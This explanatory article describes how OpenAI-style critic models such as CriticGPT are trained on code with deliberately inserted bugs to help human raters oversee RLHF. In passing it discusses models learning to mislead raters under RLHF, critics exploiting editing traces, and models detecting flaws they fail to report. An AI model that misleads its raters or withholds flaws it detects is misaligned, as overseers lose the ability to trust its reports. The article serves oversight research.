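# Training error-finding critic models on deliberately inserted errors

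## Why critics are trained on inserted errors

A critic is a language model that takes a question and an answer and reports errors in the answer. Its critique usually consists of comments on quoted parts of the answer, such as a note that a line of a program fails on an empty list or that a sentence in a summary contradicts the article. Critics mostly help people judge answers they could not easily check alone. To train a critic, a developer needs answers paired with correct criticism, which are hard to get. One way to create these pairs is to deliberately insert errors into good answers. The developer then trains the critic to find those errors.

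### What a critic is for

Developers commonly tune chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a number r, chosen so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large difference into near certainty. The reward model is trained only to predict raters' judgments, and nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is right.

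Human raters often misjudge model outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with Python experience ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program was correct. The students could run the program on their own test cases, but they still misjudged 31.3% of the programs. Another group had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have produced a 50% error rate, and the group erred more than 40% of the time.

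Those figures describe raters facing a model before RLHF. Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF raised the error rate on programs to 45.7%, but this finding is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training runs had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer held enough information to answer the question. After they repaired one of the question-answering setups and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common practice and that a reward model without the passage imitates a rater with no time to read it. The dispute does not undermine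 the finding that raters had high error rates, but how much RLHF adds to them is much less clear.

An error that nobody notices costs the model nothing, but that alone does not make errors more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a trait spreads. Their own case is agreement with a user's false beliefs, but their theorem holds for any trait that one can mark in an answer, "contains an error" included. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to some prompt are flawed before RLHF. A small amount of RLHF then changes that share by roughly

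β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of flawed answers − average reward of sound answers)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Errors spread, in other words, if flawed answers outscore sound ones on average, perhaps because a confident wrong answer reads better than a hesitant right one. A critic works on the last factor. If it shows raters the errors they would have missed, flawed answers lose reward.

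OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that the raters' job gets harder as models improve, since the remaining mistakes are subtler. Critics can help people catch some of the errors that raters miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique found a serious one in 24% of cases, while a second rater working without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap somewhat overstates the critic's help, because the first group saw only answers that the critic had already picked out. Experts also overlook some errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that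 the AI reviewer had found mistakes in the authors' code, and one wrote that a human reviewer would not have looked there.

### Why ordinary answers make poor training data

A developer can train a critic by supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model further to imitate example outputs, in this case good critiques that someone has to write. The developer can also use RLHF again, this time with raters ranking critiques. Both methods require someone who knows what is wrong with the answer being critiqued.

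According to *Critique to Verify* (2025), a paper on checking mathematics, labels of right or wrong do not teach a model why a solution fails, and critiques that name the error often have to come from powerful closed models, which costs money. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project on video captions, defines a good critique as one that invents nothing, covers every error and explains how to fix each one. The difficult requirement is covering every error.

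Researchers measure the first two of those qualities with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the critic reports. If a program has four errors and the critic reports five, three of them real, then precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It stays low when either number is low, so a critic cannot get a good F1 by flagging every line. Which number matters more depends on the job. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an OpenAI code reviewer that gives up some recall for precision, because developers stop reading a tool's reports when too many are false alarms. For automatic checks used while training a code-writing model, they prefer to give up some precision for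 recall.

A person can measure a critic's precision by checking only what it reported, but measuring recall requires the full list of errors, which nobody has for an ordinary answer. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on automated judges of AI agents, the annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged something, because reviewing the rest would have meant redoing the whole evaluation. Trębacz and colleagues had the same problem. One of their tests contains only issues that people had already identified, so it cannot show whether a new issue found by the reviewer is real.

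McAleese and colleagues avoid relying on unmodified answers partly because many have no serious flaw, which makes them a poor use of raters' time. They add that raters struggle to verify obscure claims in a critique and to notice what it has left out.

People also often disagree about where the errors are. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares two people who marked errors in the same summaries, one making 176 marks and the other 154. Scoring one person's marks against the other's, as one would score a critic's, gives an F1 of 0.20, or 0.34 under a more lenient count. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each picked the step at which a long run by a software agent went fatally wrong. In 24 of 110 runs, no two of them chose the same step, and the team dropped those runs. McAleese and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better,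 and agreed noticeably more when the code came with a description of a known bug.

### One changed line

An invented example shows what insertion offers. This Python function is correct:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    """Return the last n items, or an empty list if n is zero or less."""
    if n <= 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
```

An editor changes the third line to `if n < 0:` and writes a note: "When n is 0, the function returns the whole list instead of an empty one. The condition should be n <= 0." The note is accurate, because Python treats `items[-0:]` as `items[0:]`, which is the whole list. The function still works for every other whole number, so a quick test would probably miss the bug.

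The edit shows where the error is, the note explains it, and the original function is the corrected version, so nobody has to search for the error. With light rewording, the note can serve as an example critique for supervised fine-tuning. For RLHF, a rater who has the note can rank critiques quickly, placing one that mentions n = 0 above one that complains about variable names.

The original function is also useful because, if it is correct, any bug a critic reports there is a hallucinated bug, meaning one that does not exist. But longer answers often contain errors before any are inserted. Recall measured with inserted errors therefore covers only those errors, and a person still has to decide whether anything else the critic reports is real.

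### Inserted and natural errors

An inserted error is one that a person, program or model put into an answer on purpose. A natural error is one that a programmer or model made while trying to be correct. Developers train the critic on inserted errors but want it to find natural ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the examples a model trained on and those it handles in use, and transfer is the degree to which its skill carries over despite that difference. The cases in the following sections test that transfer.

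Inserted and natural errors can differ in both type and frequency. Imitating natural errors requires knowing what they look like, and *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes research on this as fragmented, with each study covering one kind of model or one kind of bug. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses 20,000 corrupted steps of logical reasoning to train models that grade reasoning step by step. It cuts back the most common error types for balance but keeps some, such as mistakes with "exclusive or", relatively frequent because its templates produce them readily. Both choices are sensible, but neither depends on how often a language model makes those mistakes naturally. A critic may learn these proportions. McAleese and colleagues noticed that their critic tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among its inserted bugs.

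Inserted errors can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A careless editor inserts obvious errors, while an editor trying to fool a reader may insert bugs that are harder to find than most accidental ones. In OpenAI's code data, the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural ones, but the natural set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught, which skews it towards easier bugs.

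Traces of the editing are perhaps the most worrying difference, because a critic could use them to score well without learning to find errors. In the function above, the description still specifies an empty list when n is zero, but with the changed line the function no longer returns one. A critic trained on thousands of such edits could learn to look for mismatches between description and code, which would catch this bug. But a programmer who had never thought about n = 0 would probably have written neither that part of the description nor the check, so there would be no mismatch to find.

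Models can pick up differences that people cannot see. For *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers recreated eight classes of photographs with modern image generators and found that a neural network could easily tell the copies from real photographs, though the human eye could not. A network could therefore do well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, and a developer who tested only on synthetic images would not find out. According to the paper, however, a normal training run would almost never produce such a network, and in practice the error on synthetic images roughly indicated the size of the error on real ones. For code, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to separate tampered programs from sound ones. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, which rules out a glaring giveaway but doesn't show whether the larger models were recognising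 the bug itself or traces of the edit.

### Summaries written to mislead

In the work that led to OpenAI's code critic, researchers used deliberate errors as a test before using them as training data. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to critique summaries that cover one aspect of a text. In one example, the question is about a story's setting, the model answers that it is a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is actually a video game, Minecraft. Contractors wrote more than 15,000 critiques of summaries, which were used to train the critic by supervised fine-tuning. Models wrote the summaries, so the flaws were natural.

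Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to write misleading summaries, which they reserved for testing. The summaries had to be severely and clearly wrong, but in ways that would take a reader a long time to notice, such as contradicting a detail buried in the text or leaving out something important that is easy to overlook. Each contractor also recorded the intended critique, usually just one. Unlike the changed line above, each misleading summary was written from scratch, but the same contractor also wrote an honest summary for comparison.

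In the main experiment, contractors looked for flaws in three kinds of summaries (model-written, honest and misleading), either alone or with eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws overall. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

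Saunders and colleagues point out a weakness in those numbers, which is that people shown eight criticisms may accept some bad ones. The misleading summaries allow a better check because their main flaw is known. Contractors found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error, which is decent evidence from a small experiment. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques made with help to be valid, about the same as the 73% for those made without it. A critic trained on natural flaws had therefore helped people find deliberate ones, but training on inserted errors depends on transfer from deliberate flaws to natural ones.

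A second test used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The model had to pick the honest one, either by estimating directly whether each summary had a flaw or by writing critiques and scoring the best of them. Direct estimation worked better no matter how many critiques the model wrote. Saunders and colleagues suspected that models can sometimes tell that a summary is poor without being able to name the fault. They suggested that a model might recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that the contractor tends to make mistakes. This is similar to detecting that a text was edited without finding the inserted error.

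Ordinary summaries still had no ground truth. Contractors comparing two critiques agreed only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. A misleading critique of a good summary could also look like a good critique of a poor one. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues moved the deliberate errors into the training data, working with code instead of summaries, and called the resulting model CriticGPT.

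## How OpenAI trained CriticGPT on tampered code

About sixteen months before the CriticGPT paper, Jan Leike, who managed the team behind it, proposed extending the test with misleading summaries to other kinds of answers. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), he described inserting a flaw into a model's answer to a real question, then showing people either the original or the flawed version to see whether they found the flaw.

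McAleese and colleagues used deliberately inserted errors to produce training data for CriticGPT. To see how much the critique data itself contributed, they kept the rest of the training close to ChatGPT's and started both models from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model).

### Inserting a bug

OpenAI took the code from questions and answers it was already using to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The contractors came from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training, and their median self-reported experience with Python was five years.

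In the contractors' first job, which OpenAI called tampering, they edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, then explained it as if they had caught it in code review, where programmers check each other's work. In the paper's example, the original function builds a list of n separate empty lists. After the edit, it returns a list containing the same empty list n times, so changing one changes them all.

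An invented example can go through the whole procedure. Suppose a user asks for a function that merges overlapping room bookings, and ChatGPT writes this:

```python
def merge(bookings):
    """Merge overlapping (start, end) bookings."""
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
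            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function goes through the bookings in order of start time. If a booking starts before the previous one has ended, the function extends the previous one. Otherwise, it adds a new entry.

A contractor first tries replacing `sorted(bookings)` with `bookings`, so that the function fails when the bookings arrive out of order. But contractors also had access to a critic, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that it missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. Here all three critiques mention the missing sort, so this bug is too easy. The contractor puts `sorted` back and changes a different line:

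```python
            merged[-1][1] = end
```

Bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 still merge correctly into one from 9 to 12. But if the room is booked from 9 to 17 and someone adds a meeting from 10 to 11, the function now returns one booking from 9 to 11, so the room looks free from 11 to 17. One of the three critiques misses this bug, so the contractor submits the tampered code.

### Bugs chosen to fool a critic

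The one-in-three rule is lenient because a bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability q on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic catches half the time therefore passes 87.5% of checks, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27%. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for themselves.

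A stricter rule might have made the data less useful. If a critic catches a bug on only some attempts, a rater can compare good critiques with bad ones, but if it never catches the bug, all its critiques fail in the same way.

Over several months of data collection, the team twice updated the critic that contractors had to fool. Much of the training data contains bugs chosen to fool ChatGPT acting as a critic, and much contains bugs chosen to fool an early version of CriticGPT. Without the updates, contractors would have kept collecting bugs that exposed the weaknesses of an outdated critic.

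Researchers call this adversarial data collection and had used it for years in other tasks. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) describes several earlier projects, including one in which crowdworkers wrote claims to fool an automatic fact-checker. Some projects ran for several rounds, using the examples from each round to train the model that people had to fool in the next. In one, models trained this way were harder for people to fool than models trained on standard data.

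The method can also produce examples that differ from a model's ordinary inputs. For *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote reading-comprehension questions that a model would answer wrongly. When that model was weak, the questions were also decent training data for ordinary questions. Two newer models trained on them scored only 2.1 and 2.8 points lower on an ordinary test than when trained on ordinary questions. Questions written against stronger models seemed to differ more from ordinary ones, although, according to the paper, the newer models may instead have been bad at learning from questions designed to beat them.

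CriticGPT's training carries the same risk. Contractors who have to insert bugs that a better critic misses will look for stranger ones, which may be less like the bugs ChatGPT writes by accident.

### Ranking the critiques

After inserting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the tampered code. Models wrote three of them. The other was the "gold critique", which the team assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. For the booking function, the four might look like this:

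| Critique | Quoted code and comment | Mentions the inserted bug | Invents a problem | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | `merged[-1][1] = end`: a booking inside a longer one cuts the longer one short. Keep the later end time. | Yes | No | 7 |
| A | `merged[-1][1] = end`: this can reduce the end time when bookings are nested. Also, `merge` is a vague name. | Yes | No | 6 |
| B | `def merge(bookings)`: the function has no type hints and its name is vague. | No | No | 3 |
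| C | `start <= merged[-1][1]`: on the first booking the list is empty, so this line crashes. | No | Yes | 1 |

Critique C describes a hallucinated bug. The list really is empty at first, but Python evaluates `merged and ...` from left to right and stops if `merged` is empty, so it never reaches the part that would crash. The comment sounds expert, and a rater in a hurry might well believe it.

The "mentions the inserted bug" column corresponds to critique-bug inclusion, the main measure for most of the project. It records whether a critique points out a particular bug specified in advance. Contractors rated this from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included), with 4 for unsure. If they had inserted several bugs, they gave a separate rating for each.

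Critique-bug inclusion resembles recall, but it ignores other bugs in the code and does not penalize false claims. A critic could therefore raise its score by complaining about every line. To counter this, contractors also rated whether the critique missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint), whether it contained a "fake problem", and how concise it was. Finally, they rated its overall quality relative to the other three critiques. Their instructions favoured critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, without nitpicks.

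McAleese and colleagues showed contractors all four critiques together because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate tasks. Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of their tasks, 14% for the median contractor.

Having the same contractor insert the bug and rate the critiques saves a lot of work because, as OpenAI's announcement put it, the person who inserted the bug can easily tell when a critique has caught it. But contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. Although the team hid where each critique came from, a contractor would presumably recognise a description they had just written. Contractors did occasionally rate a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

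This favouritism may have influenced what the critic learned. Gold critiques averaged 126 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the models' critiques of tampered code averaged 310. If contractors overrated their own critiques, they also overrated short critiques that stick to the inserted bug. CriticGPT wrote shorter critiques than ChatGPT, though the instruction to be concise could explain that just as well.

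### Why a known bug helps

McAleese and colleagues had four reasons for tampering with code instead of relying on contractors to rank critiques of ordinary answers. Contractors struggle to verify obscure claims and to notice missed bugs, and many ordinary answers contain no severe bug. Style also affects which critique people prefer, so a well-written critique can look better than it is.

Knowing about a bug in advance helps contractors most in noticing when a critique misses it. Without the gold critique, a contractor looking at the booking function might prefer critique B to critique A because B is tidier, and not realise that B missed a serious bug. With the gold critique, the contractor only has to check whether each critique mentions nested bookings. The gold critique helps much less with critique C, because the contractor still has to work out whether the code crashes on an empty list.

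Tampering also gives the critic training examples that are closer to what it will read in use than an existing collection of human programmers' bugs would be. Apart from the edited part, a tampered answer is code that ChatGPT wrote for a real user.

In episode 24 of the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan told Leike that people might reward critiques that merely sound good (Filan, 2023). They would then use the resulting critic to judge further critiques, and get better and better at finding things that only seem like problems. Leike called the concern valid and said that researchers would have to measure how much this happens. He argued that with inserted flaws, someone can verify the reason why the changed answer is supposed to be worse, which is much easier than searching for a flaw. When Filan pressed him, Leike conceded that even this is not truly "ground truth".

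In the booking example, the contractor can confirm the bug by running the function on two nested bookings. Some inserted bugs are harder to confirm, and the original code may have bugs of its own. Leike told Filan that the starting answer does not have to be perfect. That is true for testing whether a critic finds the inserted bug, but a contractor who knows about one bug may wrongly dismiss a correct report of another.

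### How much the raters agreed

To test whether knowing about a bug makes critiques easier to judge, McAleese and colleagues measured how closely contractors agreed when rating critiques of code with inserted bugs. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Agreement was highest on whether a critique had caught the inserted bug, and lower on whether it was comprehensive, hallucinated a problem or contained a nitpick. Knowing about the bug therefore makes the first question much easier to answer, but the others remain largely matters of judgment.

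A known bug also raised agreement between contractors about which critique was better overall. To measure this, the team counted how often two contractors who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one, breaking ties at random. They compared agreement on poorly rated ChatGPT answers that had no reference bug with agreement on code that had an inserted bug and a description of it.

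This supports the case for tampering, but the inserted bugs were also more severe on average, and two people may agree about critiques more easily when one critique has missed something serious. Showing contractors the same code with and without the description would separate the effect of the description from that of severity. The distinction matters less for training, since tampering supplies both the description and the severe bug.

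McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement among contractors also explains why critics did much worse when the team left tampered code out of training. If contractors disagree about which critique is better, their ratings give the reward model little consistent signal.

### From rankings to a trained critic

The training set also contained critiques of unmodified answers. McAleese and colleagues report the total and average lengths of the texts in the set, and dividing the total by the average gives roughly 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. By that count, about 56% of the answers were tampered with, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of them as the large majority. The same calculation gives three model critiques for each tampered answer, as expected, and four for each unmodified answer, which had no gold critique.

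OpenAI then trained a reward model on the contractors' overall rankings. It had described this technique in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Four ranked critiques make six pairs, which in the booking example are gold over A, gold over B, gold over C, A over B, A over C and B over C.

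For each pair, the training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(better critique) − r(worse critique))

where r is again the reward model's score and σ the S-shaped function. Suppose the reward model gives critique A a score of 1.2 and critique C a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were the other way round, σ(−1) would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31, so the training would push A's score up and C's down. The InstructGPT team averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt and processed them together, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset.

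OpenAI trained CriticGPT's reward model on all the critique comparisons and on as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the computing budget allowed. The model learned to predict only the overall rating, so critique-bug inclusion (whether a critique caught the bug) affected it only through contractors who gave those critiques a higher overall rating. If a contractor had preferred a polite critique that missed the bug, the reward model would have been trained to prefer it too.

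The team then trained the critic to get higher scores from the reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this algorithm, which repeatedly samples a model's outputs and makes those with better-than-expected rewards more likely, while removing the incentive to change their probabilities too much in one update. For CriticGPT, the outputs were critiques of the questions and answers that the team had used to train the reward model.

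CriticGPT learned from the gold critiques only through the reward model. McAleese and colleagues list no step that trained it to imitate them, whereas Saunders and colleagues had trained their summary critic to imitate human-written critiques. CriticGPT could therefore describe the nested-bookings bug in its own way, or report a different bug if the reward model scored that highly.

### Could a critic detect the edit instead of the bug?

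When Leike presented the idea of deliberately damaging answers in 2023, an audience member worried that a model might detect traces of the editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that these traces could be difficult to remove and said that how much they would matter in practice was an open question.

To look for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers they called discriminators, which were language models that estimated the probability that a program was good. The team wanted the best discriminators it could get, so it trained them on pairs of good and bad code that included a large amount of extra code from other sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on tampered and untampered code, so that guessing would score 50%.

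Accuracy rose smoothly with the computing power used to pretrain the discriminators, and the small ones did poorly. A small model would probably have learned to spot a crude trace, such as unusual spacing around every edit, but a large one could still use subtler cues. In the booking function, it might flag the missing `max` because a programmer who remembered to sort the bookings would probably have included it too.

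In the interview with Filan, Leike explained how researchers could also use the discriminators to estimate what a critic can detect but does not report. They train a model to distinguish good answers from flawed ones, then compare its accuracy with how often its critiques identify the flaw. The difference is the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would be worrying because the model could detect flaws without reporting them.

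This reasoning assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model has learned. Leike thought there was good reason to expect that, because the training can adjust every part of the network at once. He gave a deliberately unrealistic example in which a single neuron indicated whether code was bad. Each example of code could rule out about half of the candidate neurons, so the number of examples needed to find the right one would be the logarithm of the number of neurons, or about 20 for a million neurons.

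Saunders and colleagues had found that models were better at detecting flaws in summaries than at describing them, with no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap. McAleese and colleagues found the opposite pattern with tampered code. Their critics could often name a bug in code that their largest discriminator had confidently judged to be fine. In the tenth of cases where that discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs.

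A discriminator's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can find, possibly because a discriminator must give its verdict immediately, while a critic quotes particular lines and writes about them, and so can use more computation on each part of the program. A small discriminator-critique gap is also less reassuring than Leike hoped, because both the discriminator and the critic may have failed to draw on information the model contains.

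The 54% is also relevant to the audience member's worry. In those cases the discriminator had found no useful trace of tampering, or a misleading one, and the critics still described the bug more often than not, so they must have used something beyond the discriminator's cues. In the other nine-tenths of cases, traces of editing could still have helped a critic decide where to look, though it had to explain the actual bug to get credit.

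### Searching for a longer critique

After training, CriticGPT tended to write short critiques, which contain fewer false claims but can miss bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs whenever the critic reviews an answer. Like an ordinary beam search, it extends several unfinished texts at once and keeps only the most promising, but it also forces the critic to keep finding new passages to criticise.

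A critique consists of quoted pieces of the answer, called highlights, each followed by a comment. The search starts by writing the marker that opens a highlight, so the critic has to quote some code. The critic then completes the critique in four different ways, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.

In the next round, the search takes each of the two surviving critiques and removes the marker that ended it. It also deletes the last paragraph if that paragraph contains no highlight, which gets rid of closing remarks. Then it opens another highlight and has the critic continue in four ways. That produces eight new critiques, from which the search again keeps two. There are four rounds in all, the first with four candidates and the other three with eight each:

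4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28

The search does not have to choose a critique from the last round. It compares all 28 and selects the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is the amount added to a critique's reward score for each highlight it contains. Suppose the search produces critiques with one, three and five highlights, and their reward scores are 2.0, 1.7 and 0.6. If the modifier is 0, the critique with one highlight wins. At 0.3, the totals are 2.3, 2.6 and 2.1, so the critique with three highlights wins. At 0.6, the totals are 2.6, 3.5 and 3.6, so the critique with five highlights wins despite its poor reward score.

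In the booking example, the critic might stop after quoting `merged[-1][1] = end` and explaining the bug. The search would then make it quote another line, and because the code has no other serious bug, it might report the nonexistent crash from critique C. A good reward model would give the longer critique a lower score for that, but with a high enough length modifier, the search would return it anyway.

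Whoever runs the critic can change the modifier without retraining anything. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, and the trained critic's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. When they applied the same search to ChatGPT, the averages were four, five, six and seven. They could not say which setting would be best for RLHF, because finding out would have meant collecting separate human ratings and training a separate model for each setting. Unless they state otherwise, their CriticGPT results come from the critic with this search, at the setting that averages four highlights.

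## How CriticGPT did on inserted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of ChatGPT's code with known bugs. Human Inserted Bugs contains answers with deliberately inserted bugs, held out of training. Human Detected Bugs contains answers with ChatGPT's own mistakes. A rater doing ordinary work on ChatGPT's training had given each of these answers a low score and described a clear problem with it. CriticGPT's training data looked much more like the inserted set, so the detected set is the main test of whether its training transferred to natural bugs.

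### What the two test sets contain

The detected set leaves out every bug that the original rater missed, which skews it towards easier and less severe ones. Contractors reviewing code without help wrote comprehensive critiques more often for detected bugs than for inserted ones. The team also chose cases where the rater had described the bug well, which probably leaves out bugs that are hard to explain.

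A hypothetical example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose ChatGPT writes 50 easy bugs, which raters catch 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they catch 20% of the time. The detected set then contains 40 easy bugs and 10 hard ones. A critic that finds 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones would score 78% on that set, but 60% on all 100 bugs and 42% on the 50 that raters missed, which are the ones they need a critic for.

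The inserted set is also biased, because contractors chose bugs that fooled a critic, which for much of the data was ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore probably does worse on this set than it would on equally severe bugs that nobody had checked against it, which makes CriticGPT look better in comparison. Nobody checked whether a second contractor would miss the bugs, so this selection should, if anything, favour people over the models.

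For the human comparison, contractors from the ChatGPT pool wrote critiques. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time. Other contractors then compared the critiques while looking at a description of the known bug. Unlike in the training data, nobody rated their own critique.

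### Results on inserted bugs

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. ChatGPT, given only a prompt asking for a critique, caught many more of these bugs than people did, and CriticGPT caught still more.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why they did so badly. The main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. Contractors also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard. The team thought some people could surely beat the models. But the contractors were the people who produced ChatGPT's training data, so they were the right comparison for OpenAI's purposes.

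A developer could also get a better critic by training a larger model. The team trained models of different sizes and measured how often each missed an inserted bug. Larger versions of ChatGPT missed fewer bugs, but CriticGPT missed fewer than ChatGPT at the same size, even without its search procedure. Extending ChatGPT's trend suggests that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

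This is an impressive result from training on thousands of tampered answers, but it comes from what the paper calls a naive extrapolation. It also applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. McAleese and colleagues give no such figure for natural bugs.

### Results on ChatGPT's own bugs

On the detected set, CriticGPT still won most of its comparisons:

| Comparison on detected bugs | How often contractors preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
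|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The top two results are easy to confuse because both round to 63%. The paper's abstract reports the comparison with people, and OpenAI's announcement reports the one with ChatGPT. The intervals shown are 69% intervals, which extend only about one standard error each way and so are narrower than the usual 95% ones. The 95% intervals would run from roughly 58% to 67% against people and 57% to 69% against ChatGPT, so both would still exclude an even split.

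The paper's charts put such preferences on the Elo scale, which chess players use for rankings. A contractor prefers critic A to critic B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two critics' ratings. Winning 80% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and winning 62.8% of the time to about 90. The models' lead over people was therefore much smaller on natural bugs.

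Part of the drop reflects stronger competition rather than a failure of transfer, because people write better critiques of the detected bugs. The comparison with ChatGPT is a better measure of what the training did, since both models started from the same checkpoint and neither was used to choose the detected bugs. However, it measures which critiques contractors preferred, not how many bugs each model found. According to OpenAI, contractors preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems.

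One of the paper's examples shows what a natural bug and a mixed critique look like. The question, which Neil Perry and colleagues had used in research on AI assistants and insecure code, asks for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4's answer relied on this check:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

CriticGPT found a real security hole in the check, which an attacker could get past by giving a directory a similar name. For example, the function would open a file in `/safedir_old` because its path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT also suggested a suitable replacement, `os.path.commonpath`. But it then criticized the function for opening files only for reading and for having error messages that might reveal sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues say that it overstated how serious those other issues were.

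### Hallucinated bugs and human help

In another example, CriticGPT reviewed encryption code written by a person, and at least one of its comments described a bug that did not exist, according to the paper's caption. The mistaken comment is probably the warning that the code imported a library under the wrong name, `Crypto` instead of `Cryptodome`, since the library, PyCryptodome, uses the name `Crypto` by design. CriticGPT was right in a second comment that the code discarded the tag that lets a recipient check whether anyone has altered the message. A rater who did not know the library could easily have accepted both comments.

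People hallucinated the fewest bugs on the detected set and ChatGPT the most, with CriticGPT in between. Nitpicks followed the same order. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rates of both as still quite high.

The researchers also tested whether people could remove the false claims. Contractors were given a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks but were no more comprehensive, probably because contractors often deleted comments but seldom added new ones.

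They also often left comments unchanged, and some false claims survived. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the 60.4% from the table, which measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not whether assisted people judged the code correctly more often.

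Throughout the project, critics that caught more real bugs also hallucinated more, and the search procedure's length modifier controls this tradeoff. On the detected set, people working with CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any setting, producing more comprehensive critiques for the same amount of false material.

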